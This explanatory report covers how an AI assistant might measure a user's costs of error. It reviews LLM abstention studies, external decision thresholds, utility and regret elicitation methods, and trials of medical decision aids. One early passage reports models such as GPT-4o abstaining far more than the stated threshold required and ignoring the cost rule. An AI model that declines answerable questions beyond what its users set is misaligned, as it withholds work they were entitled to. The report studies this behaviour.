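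A negative score means that the answers the model chose to give were right less often than the threshold required. The model may have ignored the threshold, or it may have applied the threshold correctly but overestimated its own accuracy. Stating the user's costs more clearly would not correct that overconfidence. Having each model answer twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed improved the scores of all four models at every penalty.

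*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) separated the two explanations by measuring confidence first. The researchers tested GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, a DeepSeek model and a Qwen model, none of which is a frontier model today. Each model answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions without being allowed to abstain, and the researchers estimated its confidence from the probabilities it gave to the possible answers. They then repeated the questions and told the model to abstain if its confidence was below a threshold, which they varied from 0 to 100%.

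GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose and less when it was confident, as it should. But it did not weigh the two correctly. Leaving aside a small adjustment for how hard the question was, the threshold at which it was equally likely to answer or abstain was

threshold = 1.80 × confidence − 97.6

with both in per cent. An obedient model that was 80% confident would reach this point at a threshold of 80%, but GPT-4o reached it at about 46%. Even with complete confidence it would reach it at 82%. It therefore abstained far too often, as though it were adding its own aversion to wrong answers to the one in the instruction. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, points out that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of these questions at a threshold of 10%. Since a blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time, it should have answered all of them.

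Of the other models, Gemma gave too little weight to its confidence relative to the threshold, Qwen gave too much, and DeepSeek was about right. Under the original wording, Gemma almost never abstained until the threshold reached 80%. Kumaran and colleagues therefore generated 20 paraphrases and used the one with the highest abstention rate. Thirteen of the 20 led Gemma to abstain on more than 80% of questions at a threshold of 100%.

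### A model can abstain a lot and still ignore the threshold

Moon's own experiments, from November 2026, used smaller models whose weights anyone can download. The main set was 12 versions of four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and the questions were again short and factual. At a threshold of 0.75, these models abstained on 20% of questions on average. Moon then added one line telling them to reply with only their answer or "I abstain", and the average rose to 91%.

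With the extra line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points, so that increase does not show that the models had begun to follow the rule. Without the line, abstention fell by 5.5 points. Both changes are in the wrong direction. The table gives the averages and the results for three of the larger models that Moon tested.

| Abstention rate | Rule only, t = 0.5 | Rule only, t = 0.75 | Rule only, t = 0.9 | With extra line, t = 0.5 | With extra line, t = 0.75 | With extra line, t = 0.9 |
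|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the 12 small models | 24% | 20% | 19% | 93% | 91% | 92% |
| Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) | 17% | 16% | 14% | 38% | 40% | 41% |
| Qwen3-14B | 19% | 17% | 19% | 63% | 66% | 66% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 66% | 67% | 66% | 79% | 80% | 80% |

A model could follow the rule and still abstain at about the same rate across thresholds if its confidence in nearly every answer were below 0.5 or above 0.9. So Moon also looked at individual questions. A model that follows the rule and whose confidence stays fixed can't decline a question at a low threshold and then answer it at a higher one. Under the rule alone, the models did this on an average of 13.5% of questions, and one did so on 40%.

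Moon also gave the models the probability that their answer was correct, so they only had to compare it with the threshold. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the 12 small models averaged 0.037. Phi-4 and Qwen3-14B did better, at 0.31 and 0.46, but the table shows that this did not carry over to decisions about their own answers, where they weren't given the probability. Comparing a probability with a threshold is evidently not enough, because the model also has to estimate how likely it is to be right and use that estimate when it decides.

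These findings are compatible with the triage results. The frontier models Kalai and colleagues tested abstained more at higher thresholds, and GPT-5.4 followed nearly the whole range of cost ratios. The contrast suggests that more capable models follow the costs they are given more closely, and Smolin and Wilder found the same trend across their models. But the tasks also differ. In one, a model judges whether a patient needs emergency care, and in the other, it judges whether its own answer is right. None of these studies varied the costs of error in the ordinary errands an assistant would do for Ana and Ben.

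### What this means for asking

Suppose Ana tells her assistant that paying a fraudulent invoice would be 20 times as bad as holding a genuine one. If the assistant's model behaves the same way whatever ratio it is given, the value of information is zero and the question only burdened her. The question may even do harm, because she could reasonably believe that the assistant now takes her costs into account and check its decisions less carefully. A model that adjusts its behavior in the wrong direction would do worse than if it had never asked.

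A model that responds too weakly to the costs it is given can still be useful. Ben's cost ratio is one sixth, so he should hold a payment only if the probability of fraud is above 0.857. If the model acts as though the ratio were one half, its threshold is 0.667. It still correctly pays his invoice at a fraud probability of 0.2, and it makes a mistake only when the probability is between the two thresholds. At 0.75, for example, it would hold the payment at an expected cost of 750, when the expected cost of paying is 375.

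Before asking users anything, the developer can test whether its model follows the costs it is given by running the same cases with different stated costs and checking whether the choices change. Fine-tuning may fix a model that fails this test, but another remedy leaves the model unchanged.

### Computing the threshold outside the model

The remedy is to ask the model only for a probability and to let ordinary software make the comparison. For Ana's invoice, the steps would be:

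1. The model reads the invoice and states the probability of fraud, with nothing in the prompt about costs.
2. The software calculates Ana's threshold, 0.048, from the costs she gave.
3. The software holds the payment if the probability is above the threshold and otherwise makes it.

This follows Elkan's advice to estimate probabilities first and consider costs only at the decision. Ana's costs then have exactly the effect they should, and anyone can check the calculation afterwards. The assistant can't overreact to her costs or hold fewer payments because she said that fraud would be worse.

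The same method works for abstention. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a model gives an answer with a confidence p, and the system withholds the answer if p is below the threshold t. The researchers adopted this method after training with different thresholds in the prompt proved unstable. In one version, the reward during training is v − (p − v)², where v is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The model earns the highest expected reward by stating its actual chance of being right. For example, a model that is right 80% of the time loses 0.16 on average through the squared term if it states 0.8, and 0.20 if it claims to be certain.

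With an external threshold, the decision depends on the probability the model states. Smolin and Wilder found that, for the best models, one stated probability carried over 90% of the information about the model's decisions that they could extract from all its other responses, but much less for weak models. External thresholds may therefore work best with models that already follow instructions fairly well.

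A model's probabilities can also rank cases correctly but be inaccurate. In the triage study, most models ranked patients well but were poorly calibrated. Yamin and colleagues suggest choosing the threshold from cases that experts have already reviewed. Suppose a hospital considers a missed emergency five times as bad as an unnecessary referral, so it should refer patients whose true chance of an emergency is above 1/6. If one in six of the patients whom the model rates at 0.4 turns out to have an emergency, the hospital should refer patients rated above 0.4. The software could apply that cut-off directly. To get the same result through the prompt, the hospital would have to misstate its view and tell the model that a miss is only 1.5 times as bad.

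This correction works only while the relationship between the model's ratings and the outcomes stays the same, and Moon shows what happens when it changes. For each answer, Moon asked the model whether the answer was correct, and used questions with known answers to turn its reply into a calibrated probability. At a threshold of 0.5, the model answered 46% of the questions when an external rule based on these probabilities determined whether to answer, compared with 7% when the model decided for itself with the "I abstain" line. Answers under the external rule were right less often (71% against 82%), but there were so many more of them that the score was clearly higher. At 0.75 and 0.9, the two methods differed little.

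Those results used calibration questions from the same sets as the test questions. When Moon calibrated on one set of trivia questions and tested on another, at a threshold of 0.75, the external rule answered too many questions and scored worse than always abstaining. With the two sets swapped, the rule was too cautious but still beat the models' own decisions at a threshold of 0.5. Without calibration, the rule also scored worse than always abstaining at 0.75.

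The calibration can take little data. In one 7-billion-parameter model, 200 questions with known answers were enough for the external rule to beat always abstaining at 0.75, though 100 were not. Low thresholds like Ana's are harder to check. If 10 of 200 invoices that the model rated at about 0.05 were fraudulent, the true rate could plausibly be from about 2% to 8%, a range that includes her threshold. No single user receives enough doubtful invoices to narrow that range sufficiently, but the probability of fraud doesn't depend on anyone's costs, so a developer could pool the outcomes of many users' invoices to calibrate the model and still apply each person's own threshold.

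An external threshold also requires more information from the user than a prompt does. A language model can interpret "be careful with payments", though perhaps not as Ana meant it. To use the formula, she has to give her cost ratio as a number.

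## How can a person's costs of error be measured?

Few people could state their cost ratio if an assistant asked for it. Ana knows that a fraud would hurt her far more than a late payment, but she may never have considered whether it would be ten or thirty times worse. Decision analysts, who help people make hard choices by putting numbers on chances and values, have developed easier questions, each with its own way to calculate a ratio or a threshold from the answer.

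### Gambles, years and ratings

The oldest methods measure how much people value outcomes. Each outcome gets a utility, a number from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best. In medicine, these are usually death and full health. The cost of an error is the utility of the outcome the right action would have produced minus the utility of the outcome the error produced.

The standard gamble compares a certain outcome with a risky one. *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) gives a typical wording. The person imagines a health condition that limits their activities, and a new pill that either cures it or causes a painless death. The interviewer asks whether they would take the pill, and changes the chance of a cure until the answer changes. If that happens at 90%, living with the condition is worth as much to the person as a 90% chance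 of full health, so its utility is 0.9.

An assistant could offer Ana a similar gamble. In one option, it is certain to wrongly hold a genuine payment. In the other, there is a 95% chance that all goes well and a 5% chance that it pays a fraudster. If she finds the two equally good, a wrongly held payment has a utility of 0.95 and therefore a cost of 0.05. Paying the fraudster has a cost of 1, assuming that stopping a fraud leaves her as well off as an ordinary payment does. Her ratio is therefore 1/0.05, or 20, and her threshold is 0.05/1.05, or about 0.048.

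The time trade-off replaces the risk with a loss of time. Flood, Barlow and colleagues (2018), in *What utility scores do mental health service users, healthcare professionals and members*, asked people to imagine ten years with a condition such as psychosis and say how many of those years they would give up to be completely well. Someone who would give up four has a utility of 1 − 4/10, or 0.6. A rating scale is simpler, since the person just marks the condition from 0 to 10 and the researcher divides by ten.

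Flood and colleagues asked the same people all three questions, so the average answers can show whether the choice of method alone could change a decision. Suppose a drug always removes psychosis but always causes the side effects described in the survey. A false negative then leaves the patient with psychosis instead of side effects, and a false positive leaves the patient with side effects instead of full health. The table uses the average answers of 46 people who had used mental health services.

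| Method | Utility of psychosis | Utility of side effects | c_FN | c_FP | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating scale | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.17 | 0.53 | 76% |
| Time trade-off | 0.24 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.44 | 58% |
| Standard gamble | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 64% |

If the probability of psychosis were 70%, the thresholds from the time trade-off and the standard gamble would imply that the doctor should treat, but the threshold from the ratings would not. The survey used short fictional stories and had no questions about this treatment, so the thresholds themselves have no clinical meaning.

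Measuring the costs of two errors by different methods can distort the comparison between them. Lu, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Dermatology patient-derived health utility of facial angiofibroma associated with tuberous sclerosis complex*, asked 100 skin patients in Sydney to imagine having small benign growths on the face. The moderate form of the condition had an average utility of 0.68 on the rating scale, 0.88 by time trade-off and 0.91 by standard gamble. The loss of utility was therefore more than three times as large on the rating scale (0.32) as by standard gamble (0.09).

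People also find these questions hard. Of the 204 people who opened the survey by Flood and colleagues, 119 finished it, and most of the others left after the first story. Those who finished took 14 minutes on average, and several found the gamble confusing. Lu and colleagues used trained interviewers but still discarded 9 of 109 interviews, because the person valued every condition equally or rated blindness in one eye as worse than blindness in both.

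The time trade-off adapts better to errands such as paying a supplier's invoice, because the assistant can ask about hours instead of painless death, which users would not want to discuss for such a task. If Ana would spend one hour to prevent a late payment and twenty to prevent a fraud, her ratio is 20.

### Asking about the errors themselves

An assistant can also ask for the threshold p*, the probability at which the person would act, instead of asking for utilities. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were 20% or more, but not if it were lower. The cost of a missed cancer divided by the cost of an unnecessary biopsy equals (1 − p*)/p*, which is 0.8/0.2 here, so he considers a missed cancer four times as bad.

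Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, describe finding the threshold by starting from the extremes. A doctor clearly would not order a biopsy at a risk of 1% but would at 99%. The same is true at 2% and 98%, and the doctor keeps moving inwards until the answer is no longer obvious. In their example, the doctor would do no more than ten biopsies to find one serious cancer, which gives a threshold of 10%.

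That doctor's cost ratio is 9, because one of the ten biopsies finds the cancer and the other nine are false positives. The screening surveys counted only the false positives that people would accept for each death avoided, so a limit of ten in those surveys means a ratio of 10. The distinction matters more when the numbers are small. If Ana says she would accept two held payments for each fraud stopped, she may mean two in total, which gives a ratio of 1 and a threshold of 50%, or two genuine payments besides the fraudulent one, which gives a ratio of 2 and a threshold of 33%.

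Asking for the threshold is quick, but the person has to combine costs and chances in their head. Even doctors have no standard way of doing this. Jacobs, Keter and colleagues tried a group consensus technique in *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* (2023) because few existing methods had given satisfactory results or entered clinical practice.

In a choice experiment, people choose between options instead of naming a number. Suppose Ana can choose between two payment filters. Filter A wrongly holds 30 payments a year and lets one fraud through, while filter B wrongly holds 5 and lets two through. Filter B avoids 25 false positives but lets one more fraud through, so anyone who prefers it has a cost ratio below 25. Ana should choose B, which would cost her 4,500 a year, compared with 5,000 for A.

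One choice only puts a limit on the ratio. From many choices, researchers can estimate how much each missed fraud and each wrongly held payment reduces a filter's appeal, then divide the first figure by the second. The screening experiments asked each person eight or nine questions, which is enough to describe a group but leaves a wide margin of error for any one person.

### Rating regret

Tsalatsanis and colleagues use two rating scales, one for each error, to ask people about regret. They wanted a method as easy as a single rating scale that would still capture the trade-off between the two errors. A single scale doesn't make anyone weigh one outcome against another, and they considered the standard gamble and the time trade-off too slow, too demanding and prone to bias.

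They define regret as the utility lost by not taking the action that turned out to be right, which is the cost of the error. Both scales run from 0 (no regret) to 100 (the most regret the physician could feel). The rating for failing to give necessary treatment stands for c_FN and the rating for giving unnecessary treatment stands for c_FP, so the ratings of 60 and 30 in the earlier example gave a ratio of 2.

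Tsalatsanis and colleagues also imagine two physicians who see a patient with a 20% risk of prostate cancer. One rates their regret at 50 for a missed cancer and 10 for an unnecessary biopsy, so the threshold is 17% and the patient should have the biopsy. The other gives ratings of 70 and 60, so the threshold is 46% and the patient should not. The second physician would regret a missed cancer more than the first would, but should not order the biopsy because they would regret an unnecessary one almost as much.

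The questions cover each error as a whole because most treatments have several good and bad effects, and Tsalatsanis and colleagues doubt that anyone can accurately weigh them all one by one. Ana could likewise give a single rating to a fraud, which would mean lost money, calls to the bank and some embarrassment.

The scales work less well for people whose costs are very unequal. Someone who answers in multiples of ten can't express a ratio above 10 without giving a zero, so their threshold can't fall below 9%. Ana would have to answer 100 and 5, and the median French woman in the screening experiment 100 and a little under 4. People like them may appear more moderate than they are.

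If a physician would feel no regret about unnecessary treatment, the treatment threshold should be 0, because treating everyone would cause no regret. Tsalatsanis and colleagues give the threshold as 100%, which is correct only when the physician would feel no regret about failing to treat. Software that copied their rule would withhold treatment in the cases where it is most clearly justified.

Later studies put the questions to patients. Tsalatsanis, Barnes and colleagues (2011), in *Extensions to Regret-based Decision Curve Analysis*, adapted them for terminally ill people deciding between hospice care and further treatment. The patient rates how much they would regret continuing unnecessary treatment and missing the benefits of hospice care, and how much they would regret entering a hospice when they still needed life-sustaining treatment.

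Djulbegovic, Tsalatsanis and colleagues (2016), in *Eliciting regret improves decision making at the end of life*, tried this with 178 patients. They compared each patient's threshold with an estimate of the probability of death and recommended one of the two options. Eighty-five per cent of the patients agreed with the recommendation, and 72% made the choice it predicted. So very ill people can answer such questions, and their answers are somewhat related to what they do. But people may agree with a recommendation just because they received it, and a coin toss would predict about half of the choices between two options.

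A related method is to ask people how much error they can tolerate. In the original paper, a physician imagines 100 patients who each have a 20% risk of cancer, and says how many of the 20 cancers they could accept missing. Tsalatsanis, Hozo and Djulbegovic (2017), in *Acceptable regret model in the end-of-life setting*, asked 48 terminally ill patients similar questions. The median patient could tolerate wrongly entering a hospice only if the probability of death was above 96%, and could tolerate unnecessary treatment only if that probability was below 2.5%.

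Those answers don't help the assistant decide when the probability is between 2.5% and 96%. People who consider each error separately may accept almost no errors of either kind, but reducing one kind usually means risking more of the other. An assistant would learn more by asking Ana to compare the two errors than by asking how many frauds she would tolerate.

### Asking only what the decision requires

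To deal with one invoice, the assistant only needs to know whether the user's ratio is above (1 − p)/p, which is four when the fraud probability p is 0.2. It can ask, "Would paying one fraudulent invoice be worse for you than wrongly holding four genuine ones?" Ana says yes, so the assistant holds the payment, while Ben says no, so it pays. The assistant doesn't learn that their ratios are 20 and one sixth, but knowing them would not change either decision.

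The question is hard to answer only when a wrong answer would make little difference. If the probability of fraud were 0.05, the number in the question would be 19, and Ana might well hesitate. But her expected cost would be 95 if the assistant held the payment and 100 if it paid, so a wrong answer would raise her expected cost by only 5.

Adaptive elicitation extends this idea to decisions with many outcomes. Each question depends on the earlier answers, and the questions stop when more of them would barely improve the decision. The program that Chajewska and colleagues designed starts from the values of similar people and then repeats four steps:

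1. It finds the best decision given what it knows about the person so far.
2. It estimates how much worse, on average, that decision is than the one the person's true values would favour, and stops if the difference is small enough.
3. Otherwise, it asks the standard gamble question with the highest value of information.
4. It updates its estimate of the person's values and returns to the first step.

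To find the value of a yes-or-no question, the program works out how good its best decision would be after each answer. It averages the two results, weighted by how likely each answer is, and subtracts the value of its best decision now. The result is above zero only if at least one answer would change the decision. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) proves that the result is never negative, as long as the same actions are available before and after the question and the assistant picks the best of them. The calculation leaves out the burden of answering.

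Chajewska and colleagues tested their program on a decision about prenatal tests with 108 possible outcomes, using the recorded values of 51 pregnant women. It needed an average of 2.3 to 3.9 questions, depending on the woman's age, or 5.9 to 9.0 with a stricter rule for stopping. Most questions were far from the point where a woman would have found it hard to choose, and people answer such questions most reliably. However, the program took its answers from the recorded values, so the test did not account for women misunderstanding questions or changing their minds.

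Boutilier's *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (2002) gives every question a cost and allows for mistaken answers. It also shows that a program that evaluates only one question at a time can stop too early. In its example, six outcomes are arranged in a circle and a person greatly values two neighbouring ones, but the program isn't told which two. It can choose a safe option worth about 0.75, or a risky one that leads to either of two neighbouring outcomes with equal probability. Even if one answer reveals an outcome that the person values, the best risky option is worth only about 0.73. No single question can change the decision, so the program asks none. Two or more questions could identify the pair and raise the result to about 0.95.

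Unlike these methods, minimax regret needs no information about how common different values are. The program considers every set of values that fits the person's answers so far, finds the largest loss each action could cause, and chooses the action whose largest loss is smallest. Regret here means a calculated loss, not a feeling. Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues apply the rule to choices among complex products in *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion*. Wang and Boutilier compare ways of reducing the largest loss with as few questions as possible.

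Suppose the assistant knows only that Ana's ratio is between 1 and 30, and counts one wrongly held payment as 1. At a fraud probability of 0.2, the expected cost is 0.8 for holding and 0.2 times her ratio for paying. Compared with the better action, the assistant can lose at most 0.6 by holding, if her ratio is 1, and as much as 5.2 by paying, if her ratio is 30. So it should hold if it can't ask. Asking whether her ratio is above 4 reduces the largest possible loss to zero, whatever she answers. Asking whether it is above 10 might not help, because after a "no" the assistant could still lose 0.6 by holding and 1.2 by paying.

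Ha and Haddawy (2013), in *Problem-Focused Incremental Elicitation of Multi-Attribute Utility Models*, likewise rule out plans that cannot be best given what is already known about the person's values. They point out that long questioning is a poor use of time when little is at stake or a decision is urgent, and both situations are common in an assistant's work.

### Do people have a cost ratio to report?

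All these methods assume that Ana already has a cost ratio and that a good question can reveal it. Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* reviews decades of experiments suggesting that people often form their preferences while answering. If so, the wording and format of a question help determine the answer.

In one experiment, Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein offered visitors to a Las Vegas casino two bets. The first gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and otherwise lost 24. The second gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and otherwise lost 5. Each was worth 9 chips on average, and people chose them about equally often. But when they had to name the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, 87% of those who had chosen the first bet set a higher price on the second. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott, hoping to discredit the work, repeated it with better incentives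 and many controls and found the same reversals.

Slovic's explanation is that people who set a price focus more on the amounts they could win, because a price is also an amount of money. When he and two colleagues replaced the money with prizes such as film passes and dinners, the share of reversals fell from 41% to 24%. An assistant that asks Ana for her costs in money may therefore lead her to give too much weight to the sum a fraudster would take and too little to annoying a supplier.

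Another experiment is closer to a choice between errors, because people had to weigh deaths against costs. They considered two road safety programmes, one of which saved more lives but cost more for each life saved. Of those asked to choose between the two, 67% preferred the one that saved more lives. Other groups saw the same programmes with one figure missing, and filled in the figure that would make the two equally attractive. Only 4% of their answers implied the same preference.

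People choosing between options seem to favour the one that is best on the most important feature, which is easy to justify, while people giving a number have to weigh the amounts. Choosing between payment filters might therefore make fraud seem more important to Ana than giving a number would. The screening surveys don't fit this pattern, since the open question about numbers produced much larger ratios than the choices did. Those surveys differed in other ways too, but a designer can't correct for the format by multiplying every answer by a fixed factor.

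Slovic cites an argument he made with Robin Gregory and Lichtenstein that people who design such questions should work less like archaeologists uncovering existing views and more like architects, helping respondents build a view they can defend. The philosopher Douglas MacLean concluded that if patients form their preferences while the doctor informs and questions them, the doctor is partly responsible for the result and has to avoid dominating them. The same applies to an assistant, because asking Ana about four held payments also suggests to her that four is a reasonable number.

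Unstable answers do less harm if the assistant treats them as a range. If Ana's ratio ranged from 10 to 40 depending on the question, her threshold would be between 2.4% and 9%, and the assistant should still hold a payment with a 20% risk of fraud. Vickers and colleagues recommend a prediction model only if it gives the best results across the whole range of reasonable preferences. In the prostate example by Tsalatsanis and colleagues, using a statistical model to select patients for biopsy was best at every threshold from about 8% to 42%, so physicians with quite different values could all use it. But a range helps only if it is wide enough, and the road safety answers differed so much that they would reverse many decisions.

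Asking a second question in another format can reveal that a person's answer is unstable. Suppose Ana rates her regret at 60 for a fraud and 30 for a wrongly held payment, but then says that a fraud would be worse than four held payments. Her first answer implies a ratio of 2 and her second a ratio above 4. At a fraud probability of 0.5 the difference would not matter, since both answers favour holding the payment, but at 0.2 the first favours releasing it and the second favours holding it. Averaging the answers would hide this conflict, so it would be better to describe both errors concretely and ask her again. Tuberculosis researchers have made similar comparisons. At least four of the five studies reviewed in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* collected an intuitive threshold and also calculated one from the weights that people gave to each error.

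The assistant can also tell the person what their answer would lead to. It might tell Ana, "I would hold any payment with more than about a 5% risk of fraud, and many of those would turn out to be genuine." *Development and external multicenter validation of a multimodal nomogram integrating MRI findings*, a study of prostate cancer, has figures it could use for this. At a threshold of 25%, the study's model avoided 44 biopsies compared with an existing rule and missed no additional serious cancers. At 30%, it avoided 65 but missed six additional serious cancers. A man who had said 30% might change his mind after seeing this.

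Some evidence suggests that feedback helps. Slovic reports that preference reversals eventually disappeared in experimental markets where people repeated their decisions, saw the results and paid heavily for inconsistency. An assistant can let users repeat decisions and see the results, but it can't realistically charge them for inconsistency. Some people may also not want the details. The hospice tool lets patients see only the recommendation, without their probability of death.

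### Questions that fit into one turn

A standard gamble or time trade-off usually takes a series of questions for each outcome, and a full choice experiment takes more. Each format below could fit in a single message to Ana.

| Format | Possible question | What the answer gives | What it sacrifices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no comparison | "Would paying one fraudulent invoice be worse for you than wrongly holding four genuine ones?" | Whether her ratio is above 4 | It may not settle invoices with a lower risk, and it suggests a number to her |
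| Number of false alarms | "How many genuine payments could I wrongly hold for each fraud I stop?" | Her ratio | She can name a large number without thinking about the delays |
| Direct threshold | "How likely would fraud have to be before you wanted me to hold a payment?" | Her threshold | She has to combine costs and chances herself, and 1% and 5% may feel much the same |
| Paired regret ratings | "From 0 to 100, how much would you regret paying a fraudster, and how much would you regret holding a genuine payment?" | An approximate ratio | It takes two answers and understates very unequal costs |
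| One choice between policies | "Would you prefer 30 wrongly held payments and one fraud a year, or 5 and two?" | Whether her ratio is above or below 25 | It gives only a limit, which may be far from the ratio that matters |

For a single doubtful invoice, the yes-or-no comparison takes Ana the least effort and is the most likely to settle whether to pay it. But the number in the question comes from the assistant's estimate of the risk. If only 4% of the invoices it gives a 0.2 probability of fraud are fraudulent, it should have asked about 24 held payments instead of four. Ana would truthfully answer yes to four and no to 24, so the assistant would hold a payment it should have made. If she had given her ratio as 20, the assistant could have kept that answer and corrected only its risk estimate.

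## What has medicine learned from asking patients what they value?

Medical researchers have run more than 200 randomised trials of ways to help patients choose a treatment or decide about a screening test. Some patients, chosen at random, get help understanding their options and working out what matters to them, while the others get ordinary care. The researchers usually aimed to improve decisions rather than to measure how much worse a patient considers one error than another, but their results show how much asking people about their values changes what they choose, and how much time it takes.

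### Decisions that depend on the patient

*A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* describes shared decision-making as a process in which patient and clinician weigh the options together and agree on a plan that fits the patient's informed preferences. This process suits preference-sensitive decisions, where more than one option is medically appropriate and the best one depends on how the patient weighs the outcomes. Syrowatka, Krömker and colleagues (2016), in *Features of Computer-Based Decision Aids*, give the example of breast cancer, which a surgeon can treat by removing the whole breast or only the tumour. A decision is not preference-sensitive when the probability is above or below nearly everyone's action threshold, as with Ana's and Ben's invoices at a fraud probability of 0.95.

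A decision aid is a leaflet, video or website that prepares a patient for such a choice. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, regards the aids as a supplement to seeing a clinician, not a replacement. According to its *Patient decision aids to help people who are facing decisions*, an aid sets out the decision, describes the benefits and harms of each option, and helps the person think about which of these matter most. This last part is called values clarification. Some aids only encourage the reader to think about what matters most, while others include an exercise, such as rating or ranking the outcomes.

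### A screening example

A blood test for prostate-specific antigen (PSA) can detect prostate cancer early, but it also raises false alarms and finds cancers that would never have caused harm. In 2017 an American expert panel judged the test's benefits and harms closely balanced for men aged 55 to 69. *Evaluating two decision aids for Australian men supporting informed decisions* (Pickles, Kazda and colleagues, 2020) tested a ten-page decision aid and a two-page version on about 3,000 men aged 45 to 60.

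The aids cover 20 years of testing, from age 50 to 69. The reader learns roughly how many men avoid dying of prostate cancer because of the test, how many die of it anyway and how many are overdiagnosed. He also learns that an abnormal result doesn't always mean cancer and that the test misses some cancers. He then has to judge whether the smaller chance of dying of prostate cancer is worth the greater chance of treatment he doesn't need. About half the men thought the aids completely balanced, and a third thought they leaned towards screening.

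Pickles and colleagues counted a man's choice as informed if he scored at least 9 out of 18 on questions about the test and his intention to have it or not matched his attitude towards it. By this standard, 38% of the men who saw the long aid and 33% of those who saw the brief one made an informed choice.

This score does not include a threshold. A man can make an informed choice to have the test without anyone knowing how many false alarms he would accept, so a doctor could not use his answers to decide what to do if his risk changed.

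### What decision aids achieve

*Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (Stacey, Lewis and colleagues, 2024) combines the results of 209 trials covering 71 decisions and 107,698 participants. It is the latest version of a Cochrane review first published in 2003. The table compares people who used a decision aid with people who received usual care, which could be general information or nothing. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals, and the scores run from 0 to 100.

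| Outcome | Effect of a decision aid | Trials | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice matches informed values | 75% more people (44 to 113%) | 21 | Moderate |
| Knowledge | 11.9 points higher (10.6 to 13.2) | 107 | High |
| Accurate idea of the risks | 94% more people (61 to 134%) | 25 | High |
| Feeling uninformed | 10.0 points lower (7.7 to 12.3) | 58 | High |
| Feeling unclear about own values | 7.9 points lower (6.0 to 9.7) | 55 | High |
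| Leaving the decision to the clinician | 28% fewer people (12 to 41%) | 21 | High |
| Regret about the decision | No difference (3.1 points lower to 0.6 higher) | 22 | High |

The strongest evidence is that decision aids improve people's knowledge. Many people misjudge how likely each outcome is before reading an aid, and nearly twice as many have an accurate idea afterwards. An assistant that asks Ana about fraud and late payments without telling her how often each happens would omit the best-supported part of a decision aid.

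The result most relevant to costs of error is the increase in people whose choices matched their values, and it looks large. A summary by the American Academy of Family Physicians puts the increase at 18.6 percentage points, which implies a rise from about 25% of people to about 43%. Cochrane has only moderate confidence in this result because few of the 209 trials reported this outcome.

The usual measure also mixes values with knowledge. As in the Australian trial, people generally have to know the facts as well as choose in line with their attitude. In that trial, 28% of the men viewed testing favorably and intended to have a test, but knew too little for their choice to count as informed. If an aid taught those men the facts and they still had the test, the score would improve even though nobody had chosen differently. So some of the 18.6 points may reflect better knowledge rather than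 better-matched choices.

It is harder to say whether patients end up better off. The result for regret rules out a large benefit as well as a large harm. Stacey and colleagues also looked for evidence on whether patients later had the health outcomes they had said they cared about. According to Jordan's (2024) summary of the review, *Do decision aids help people make decisions about healthcare?*, no study had measured this. There is also too little evidence to tell whether people stick to the option they choose.

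### How much does the asking contribute?

Most of the trials in the Cochrane review tested a whole decision aid, so they can't separate the effect of asking about values from that of explaining the facts. *Clarifying Values* (Witteman, Ndjaboue and colleagues, 2021) reviewed trials that tested 43 values clarification methods separately from the rest of the aid.

The exercises lowered decisional conflict by 0.20 standard deviations (0.11 to 0.29). Decisional conflict is a questionnaire score for how uncertain, uninformed and unsupported people feel, and how unclear they feel about their values. The standard deviation varies between studies, but if it were 14 points on the 100-point scale, as in one 2024 trial, the improvement would be about 3 points.

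The exercises also reduced the share of people who chose against their stated values by 4 percentage points (2 to 6), or about one person in 25. That is much less than the 18.6 points for whole aids. The two figures come from different trials and measures, so they can't simply be subtracted, but they suggest that giving people information helps more than asking them what they value.

Asking patients what they value can affect their choice of treatment even when information alone does not. Witteman and colleagues describe a trial with 894 women who had heavy periods. Information alone did not affect which treatment the women chose. Those who also discussed what mattered to them were less likely to have the more invasive treatment, were more satisfied, and had care that cost less. By contrast, in three trials about cancer screening, exercises that asked people what they valued influenced which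 feature of the tests they called most important, but not whether they intended to be screened.

### Showing people what their answers imply

Some exercises end when the person has rated or ranked the outcomes. Others also calculate which option best fits the ratings, a method called multicriteria decision analysis. For example, a man deciding whether to have a screening test for prostate cancer might divide 100 points between lowering his chance of dying of the disease and lowering his chance of unneeded treatment. If he gives 30 to the first and 70 to the second, the program shows that declining the test fits his answers better.

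His points make sense only if they refer to how much the test changes each risk. A man who gives 95 points to avoiding death because death is terrible, without noticing how little the test lowers the risk, will get a recommendation that he might reject if he understood it. *A Systematic Review of Quantitative Health Preference Methods to Support Value Clarification* (van Til, Peay and colleagues, 2026) describes swing weighting, which addresses this by asking people to weigh the change from the worst level of each feature to the best. The threshold formula avoids the problem by keeping the probability separate from the costs.

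In the review by Witteman and colleagues, decision analysis led to more choices that matched people's stated values than the other methods did. In the five studies that compared methods directly, methods that showed people how the options fitted their values did somewhat better. In one set of experiments, people imagined that they had colon cancer and chose between two operations. Decision analysis improved the match between their values and choices, but rating scales and lists of pros and cons did not change it. However, when the reviewers grouped all the trials by whether the method showed people this fit, they found no significant difference.

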